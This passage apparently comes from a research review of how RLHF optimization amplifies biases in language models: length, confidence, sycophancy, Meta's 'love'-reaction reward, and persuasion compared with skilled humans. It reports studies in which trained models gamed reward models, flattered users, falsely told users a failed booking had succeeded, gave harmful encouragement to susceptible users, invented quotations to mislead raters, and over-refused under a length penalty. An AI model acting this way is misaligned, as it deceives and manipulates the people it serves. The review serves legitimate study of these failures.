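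The useful KL budget therefore grows roughly as ln M, which is 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. A developer with that much data has good reason to move a policy four or five standard deviations, much farther than the job applicants or even Perelman's students moved. Going further adds little quality and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The result has not yet been tested with human raters or with reinforcement learning. It also treats answers as independent draws, which real answers are not, since a reward model can learn something about one answer from others like it.

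### Where a bias stops paying

Exploiting some biases stops raising scores well within the human range. SAT essay scores rose with the number of paragraphs, from an average of 5.6 for one paragraph to 7.7 for five, but the 73 essays with six or more averaged 7.2. A straight line fitted to all the essays would predict about 8.2 for six paragraphs. The drop from 7.7 to 7.2 is more than twice its standard error and remained statistically significant after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for the number of words.

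Teachers often recommend five paragraphs, so the students who followed that advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. But if the readers did prefer five, many students had already found the best number, and a policy could gain little by going further. Six paragraphs is only about 1.9 standard deviations above the average of 3.7, and a policy could raise its average that far with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats.

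A reward model's scores can also stop rising as a feature increases. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to predict a reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. Part of the early rise may be justified because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, extra words sometimes add information. SAT scores, by contrast, still rose with length among essays of several hundred words, so the length at which scores stop rising depends on the task and the rater.

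A simple model shows what determines where a policy stops. Suppose the rating at first rises by s for each standard deviation of a feature, and this slope falls by b with each further standard deviation. The rating then peaks at s/b. If the policy maximizes the rating minus the usual KL penalty, its average displacement is

displacement = s / (b + 1/β)

where β is the optimization pressure. Take s = 0.62, the SAT figure for length, and suppose that the rating peaks three standard deviations above average, which makes b about 0.21. With β = 1 the policy moves 0.5 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.62 it would move if the slope never fell. With β = 10 it moves 2.0, compared with 6.2 on a constant slope, and with β = 100 it moves 2.9. Under weak pressure the penalty stops the policy, and under strong pressure the raters' own preferences do.

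This assumes the reward model has learned where the raters' preference bends. If it was trained only on ordinary answers, it may have learned a straight line instead. With β = 10, the policy would then move the full 6.2 standard deviations, and the raters would like its outputs slightly less than those it started with.

Developers can correct this by having people rate the new outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that the final gain increases in proportion to ln k if training covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that each further round of retraining brings less improvement. Fresh ratings can reveal a bend in the raters' preferences, but they can't remove a bias the raters still have when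 they see the new outputs.

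## How far has training moved length, confidence and agreement?

A KL budget limits how far training can move a policy. Measuring the actual change requires comparing the policy's outputs before and after training, which researchers have done for length, confidence, agreement and a few other features. They did not have people do the same tasks for the same raters, so the only human benchmarks are rough ones from exams, job applications and scientific abstracts.

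### Answers that more than doubled in length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair and was instructed to make one unhelpful, so no one had to rate them.

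| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Average length with a length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

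To isolate the effect of length, the study grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards within each group. On WebGPT, answers after training scored barely higher than answers of similar length from before training, so nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack answers had less room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

The win rates come from simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to act as raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favor length. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates in the table. On WebGPT, the length-only reward was highest at a target of 156 tokens, and the policy trained on it stopped at 118 but did almost as well as the policy that wrote 230. When the researchers instead picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate only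 48 percent. They suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding would have moved the policy far from its starting point, so it had to add length in more natural ways, such as description. Most of the 130 extra tokens from ordinary training therefore did very little to raise the win rate, even with judges who may have liked length.

Training on WebGPT lengthened answers so much that the lengths before and after hardly overlapped. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 13 percent when their averages are three standard deviations apart, so the average probably moved at least that far. People told to fake a personality test shifted their scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. If SAT students had lengthened their essays in the same proportion as the WebGPT policy, the average would have risen from 290 words to 667, more than the longest essay in the College Board's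 sample. The policy's answers were still short, at 230 tokens or about 170 words, which a person could easily write. No study shows how long people's answers would become if the same raters scored them.

The slope was much less unusual. Length correlated with the WebGPT reward model's scores at 0.72, compared with 0.62 for length and SAT scores. The raters had chosen the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model captured little else about their choices. It predicted 61.5 percent of them correctly. When it was trained on data balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, it predicted 52.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training the policy to maximize the reward model's scores therefore made its answers much longer. The claim about human findings predicts an ordinary slope with an unusually large displacement, and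 this is the clearest case of it.

How far a policy moves also depends on the developers' settings. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty held the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but made almost no difference to length on the other two datasets.

### Length under newer reward models

Many developers now correct for length when they evaluate a model. A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model's answers would win if they were as long as their competitors'. Zhao and colleagues used this measure to test a reward model they had corrected for length bias. In their test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58 percent of pairs. The corrected reward model led to higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers.

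Training without any correction no longer always makes answers much longer, either. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and its answers grew by 6 percent, from 192 tokens to 204. The run lasted only 600 updates and cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the result doesn't rule out a larger increase with longer training.

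One reason for the change is that developers of newer reward models have adjusted their training data for length, sometimes too much. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Fein and colleagues, who found that some leading reward models had come to favor short answers. This made them less likely to prefer a correct but wordy math solution to a wrong but concise one. The slope for length can therefore differ in sign between reward models, as it did between the professional scorers and the trainee teachers.

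Developers can also misjudge whether a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools answers to many prompts, but training compares a policy's answers only with its other answers to the same prompt, and the bias remained in those comparisons. On general requests, the four newer reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school math problems, all five favored longer answers.

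### Shorter answers, less accurate and more confident

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the training with a length penalty, which subtracted either 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they asked the model for the probability that its own answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
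| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

On open questions, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher stated confidence for 0.04. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these changes and considered the penalty a success. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the final accuracy of 0.41 has a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

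Removing one bias from a reward redirects the optimization toward features that correlate with that bias, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. For example, a length penalty discourages hedges such as "probably" and "in some cases" because they take up words, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher anyway.

A simple case shows how the redirection works. Suppose length, confidence and quality all follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, and the reward includes one point for each standard deviation of length. If developers remove that term, then for any other feature

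change in feature = −β × correlation between length and the feature

in standard deviations, where β is the optimization pressure. If confident answers tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5, then removing the length reward at β = 1 raises confidence by half a standard deviation. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, quality falls by 0.3.

These correlations are properties of the starting policy, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for which every such test gives the same result, though the same correction improves quality for two of them and lowers it for the other two. They also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

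The researchers did not test whether stated confidence earned the policy more reward, or whether the policy refused to answer more often, so part of the explanation remains open. Optimization can also increase behaviors other than confidence. In similar experiments by Miao and colleagues, which the researchers cite, policies trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too much.

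In the run without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were, although reward models generally favor confident answers. This matters for the comparison with people because it shows that an optimizer does not always push an available bias to the extreme, at least within 600 updates. One possible reason is that Meta had already tuned this model before releasing it, so part of the shift may have happened then. A stated confidence of 0.81 with an accuracy of 0.56 is already a large gap. Lamparth and colleagues also mention a 2024 comparison by Hosking and colleagues in which RLHF seemed to make answers sound more assertive, but the models compared also differed in other ways.

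Nobody gave the same trivia questions to people competing for the same reward. The advisors who had to compete for customers were also overconfident, and nothing in these results suggests that the trained model was more overconfident than they were.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it endorses what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of truth or good judgment. Shapira and colleagues, who derived the condition under which training amplifies a behavior, also measured how often reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

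Agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, so the three reward models favored correction most of the time. As n grew in best-of-n selection, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting model, but it came from a separate open-source project, so the three reward models may not represent the reward it was trained on.

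The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answers, and they acknowledge that the agreeing answers may also have been more encouraging or assertive. Some of the measured gap may therefore be a preference for that style. This preference would still push a policy toward agreement if agreeing answers usually have that style, but it would be a different bias to correct.

Lamparth and colleagues found no increase in how often their model abandoned correct answers when a user asked whether it was sure. The rate was 65 percent before training, 58 percent after training without a length penalty, and 65 and 60 percent after training with the penalties. None of these changes was significant, and the researchers note that the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

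The best-known increase in sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

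OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' ratings and released it. Users in a short trial had evidently rewarded behavior that OpenAI soon judged harmful. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, and it did not report the level of sycophancy before or after the update. The episode therefore shows the direction of the shift but not its size. There is also no human benchmark, such as how often a paid adviser endorses a client's bad idea.

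### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta published the kind of figures that are missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Users give a heart to only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

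| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore pushed the models toward ending conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

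This habit is easy to notice, but it explains little of the gain. If about 2 percent more replies contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to get a heart, the rate of hearts rises by about 2 percent, not 28. Han and colleagues attribute the main effect to a more cheerful tone, which is harder to recognize as an exploit and may partly be what users want. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, so the 16 percent drop doesn't measure how much less helpful users found the replies.

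Length hardly moved because the researchers had checked in advance that the heart reward correlated only weakly with it. They changed the slope for length before training, and length moved little even over about 10,000 updates. A run that long gives better evidence than a short one would that developers can limit a particular bias if they know to look for it.

### Users who reward harmful advice

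In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated users with small language models, because it would be unethical to train a model on real people to see whether it learns to harm them. They started from a safety-trained Llama model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

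In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, and rewarded the policy for giving it. The policy began to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

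The policy also learned to target susceptible users. Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy scenario responsive to harmful encouragement, and gave them background descriptions that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. It often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

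From the raters' average preference, we would expect the opposite. Suppose encouragement gains one point with 2 percent of users and loses one point with the other 98 percent. It loses 0.96 points on average, so a performer who had to give everyone the same speech would avoid it. But if the prompt contains clues about the user, training can raise the probability of encouragement for the 2 percent and lower it for the rest. Salespeople and swindlers can also pick their targets, and the experiment doesn't show whether the policy was better at it than they are.

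The size of the shift is weak evidence about real users, because the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward harm. In one scenario, which they describe as unrealistic, users who take harmful advice go on to have a good experience. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible raters, but not how many such people there are or how clearly they reveal their susceptibility.

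### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or posts about the same subject, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, using different personas. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning texts. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the results for false or harmful content.

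The shift column is calculated from the published percentages, on the assumption that each problem appears when an underlying tendency, distributed as a bell curve, crosses a threshold.

| Problem | Model | Before | After | Shift (standard deviations) | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | 0.13 | 50.5% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | 0.06 | 55.9% |
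| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.7% | 29.9% | 0.09 | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 25.0% | 0.06 | 54.9% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | 0.12 | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 0.12 | 54.9% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 0.46 | 57.5% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −0.18 | 52.4% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, such as 189 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. The absolute levels remained low, and in one case disinformation fell while the posts became more popular. The training method would be expected to produce small shifts, because choosing the better of two outputs changes the output distribution by at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence. If ratings are normally distributed, that choice raises the average rating by 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers did this only once, and repeated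 rounds could have produced much larger shifts.

Dishonesty also can't explain most of the gain in sales. Llama's trained pitches won 55.9 percent of the time, but only 0.32 percent more of them misrepresented the product. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the win rate would have risen by just 0.16 points. Qwen's misrepresentation increased more, but its sales barely rose. The rise in dishonesty looks more like a side effect of a persuasive style than the reason the models won.

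El and Zou checked one result by asking people to choose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models. People picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost the same rate as the simulated customers, so the simulation predicted their preferences well. No professional copywriters or campaign staff took part, so the study can't show whether the models were less honest than professionals.

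Goodbyes rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of the replies from Meta's model, a shift of 0.54 standard deviations on the same scale. Job applicants differed from non-applicants by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness. The spread of the word "novel" in abstracts of NIH-funded research was a shift of roughly one standard deviation, larger than any in El and Zou's table. That shift took 35 years, whereas Meta trained each version of its model in one or two days.

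## Are human raters fooled more, or only the reward model?

El and Zou had people check one of their results, but reward models or simulated raters judged most of the other trained policies. A policy that does well with such a judge may be exploiting an error that people don't make, in which case its outputs wouldn't fool them. Findings about human raters apply to the policy only if it exploits a weakness that people have too.

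### Errors that people do and do not share

A simple model splits a reward model's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + private error

A reward model's score can be divided into quality, shared bias and private error. The shared bias comes from weaknesses in the model's raters that other people also have. The private error belongs only to the reward model. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, any gain in the score divides among them in proportion to their variances, as in regressional Goodhart. Suppose quality accounts for half the variance and each of the other parts for a quarter. Training that raises the score by 4 points then raises quality by 2 and each of the others by 1. New human raters respond to quality and the shared bias, so their ratings would rise by 3. The difference between the rise in their ratings and the rise in quality, here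 1 point, measures how far the policy has exploited people and not just the reward model.

When optimization is heavy enough, people can tell that the outputs have gotten worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to write summaries and had people judge the results at increasing KL divergence. The summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its scores correlated negatively with human preferences. On ordinary outputs, the same kind of reward model had nearly matched people's judgments. It scored edited summaries above the originals 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1 percent of the time. Errors that only the reward model makes can therefore dominate among heavily optimized summaries even when they hardly matter among ordinary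 ones.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, so their curves can't separate the two kinds of error in people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this substitute is usually much larger than the reward models under test because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

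How much people share a reward model's bias depends on the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often reward models and people prefer a version of an answer with a particular feature added. The rates differed by more than 50 percentage points for vagueness and jargon, but only by about 15 for structured formatting. A policy that learns to write jargon is therefore mostly exploiting the reward model, whereas structured answers are roughly what people like. Language models used as raters also differed from human preferences, most on length and vagueness, which is a reason to give less weight to win rates from simulated annotators.

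People share the preferences for length and agreement that training can amplify, though not always to the same degree. Lamparth and colleagues cite work that found that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

### Three minutes per question

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human raters and a separate measure of quality, using two tasks that have answer keys. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

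For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the policy if its program passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human raters, who had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

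Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers with the passage in front of them. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs and could run them on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with everything. The raters had three minutes per question or ten per program and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

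The last row of the table shows the rise in the false positive rate on the same bell-curve scale as the shifts calculated for El and Zou's results.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
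| Shift in acceptance of wrong outputs (standard deviations) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Approval rose in all three runs, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. After training with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged the answers 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes per question before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The result was also not caused by a few gullible people, since more than 70 percent of the raters made more errors after training in each run.

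### How the policy misled them

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but it did so more convincingly after. On a question about the possible effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model picked the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more funds, and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. A rater agreed and gave the statistics as the reason. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through its argument.

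The trained policy's incorrect programs often passed every test a rater wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. For one problem, its program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests.

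The exploit worked on people as well as on the automatic reward because the reward scored programs much as people did. The two-test reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. But Wen and colleagues designed the reward to score programs this way, so the programming run doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have learned to do so.

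They also trained policies using the answer key as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness now improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This control rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing regardless of the reward. It is less informative about explanations because the reward depended only on which answer the policy chose. The policy's arguments stayed unpersuasive, and raters often marked themselves unsure.

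### Did the training give honesty a chance?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. Neither the policy nor its reward model could usually tell which answer was right, so there was little to reward except a plausible argument. When the researchers repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

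They then fixed the run that used the general reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't fully explain the original result.

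Wen's side replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They wrote that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long source. The comparison is partly fair. At 250 words a minute, reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, five times what the raters had. But a rater with the passage can still check whether a quotation is real, which a reward model without the passage can't do. Wen's paper also did not mention these restrictions and presented its setup as standard practice.

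The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, and it suggests that the published effect sizes are too large for a normal training run. It does not change the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, so they shared the reward model's weakness that the policy exploited. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or the programming runs. Their repaired policy was still wrong 28 percent of the time, and nobody has measured whether those errors had become more convincing.

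Both sets of results fit the covariance rule for training. If the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it, correctness correlates strongly with reward, so training makes answers more correct. If they can't, the reward varies only with how plausible an answer sounds. Shared weaknesses should therefore matter most on questions whose answers are hard for both people and models to check.

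The value of advice often becomes clear only later. *RLHS* (2025) reports that people who rated a consultation as soon as it ended often misjudged how useful it had been, and that training on such ratings moved models away from what users needed. The paper proposes simulating the consequences of the advice before asking for a rating. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) all became more common on one of the benchmarks. These increases accompanied the higher ratings, but that doesn't show which habits raised the ratings.

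### People and a model before the same quiz takers

None of these experiments had people compete with the policy. Persuasion studies do compare humans with AI, by randomly assigning each listener to a human or an AI persuader.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave participants a quiz of ten two-option questions. As they answered, a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, argued for one of the options. The option they argued for was correct about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. Another group took the quiz alone.

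| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Followed the persuader to a right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader to a wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer (70.2% alone) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (70.2% alone) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

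The overall difference of 7.6 points is a little under 0.4 standard deviations among quiz takers, and it did not appear with every model. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 did no better than the human persuaders overall, although it was 6.5 points better at leading people to wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first study.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave 4 points on the tenth. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong arguments, compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Quiz takers did not know whether their partner was a person, but they apparently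 learned to distrust something in the way Claude argued.

A human rater who reads many outputs from one policy could become suspicious in the same way, but a fixed reward model would keep rewarding a style that people had tired of.

The linguistic analysis suggests that confident wording explains part of Claude's advantage. Claude used more *maximizers*, words such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more got more compliance. The statistical model attributes about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage to these words. But DeepSeek used them even more often and persuaded fewer people, so they explain at most part of Claude's success. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. They had money at stake but no training or practice, so their results are a weak guide to how skilled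 persuaders would perform.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best available comparison of AI persuaders with skilled people. It covers 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

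The researchers chose human persuaders who would be hard to beat. Some were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the policies that all the persuaders argued about, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

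The table gives each group's effect on agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

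The last figure compares coached debaters with the AI persuaders in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

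The AI also changed people's behavior more than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

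### More claims per conversation

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To test whether speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

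The researchers attribute the AI's lead mainly to the number of factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for claims, the researchers found no significant difference between people and AI. Each additional claim therefore had a similar effect whoever made it, but the models made many more claims.

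Coaching taught debaters to do more of what worked, but their typing speed limited how much more they could do. A rough calculation shows how little they could gain. The published changes from coaching imply that they made only about 3 claims per conversation beforehand. The AI made about 12 times as many, which is 3.6 doublings, and led by 6.0 points, or about 1.7 points per doubling. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 percent, or about 0.6 of a doubling, which should have gained them 1.0 point. Their measured gain was 1.0 point, too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

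The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI still made more than twice as many as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. Speed and length may have their own effect, perhaps because long, rapid messages leave listeners less time to think of objections. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims on its own, so part of the link between claims and persuasion may reflect other habits of persuaders who cite many facts.

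The results did not support the explanation based on confident words. The AI persuaders used fewer maximizers than people did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce the AI's lead. What persuades people may differ between the short quiz chats and the long policy discussions, so the slope for confidence measured in one setting is a poor guide to the slope in the other.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A policy could exploit this kind of shared weakness, because a listener or a hurried rater can more easily see that an argument contains many factual claims than tell whether they are true.

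### Separating training from general ability

The AI persuaders might have beaten people because training had shaped them to please, or because they knew more and wrote faster. An earlier set of experiments helps to separate these explanations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

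To isolate the effect of general ability, the researchers gave models of very different sizes the same additional training for conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model raised its effect on listeners by 1.8 points. The larger models were also more accurate.

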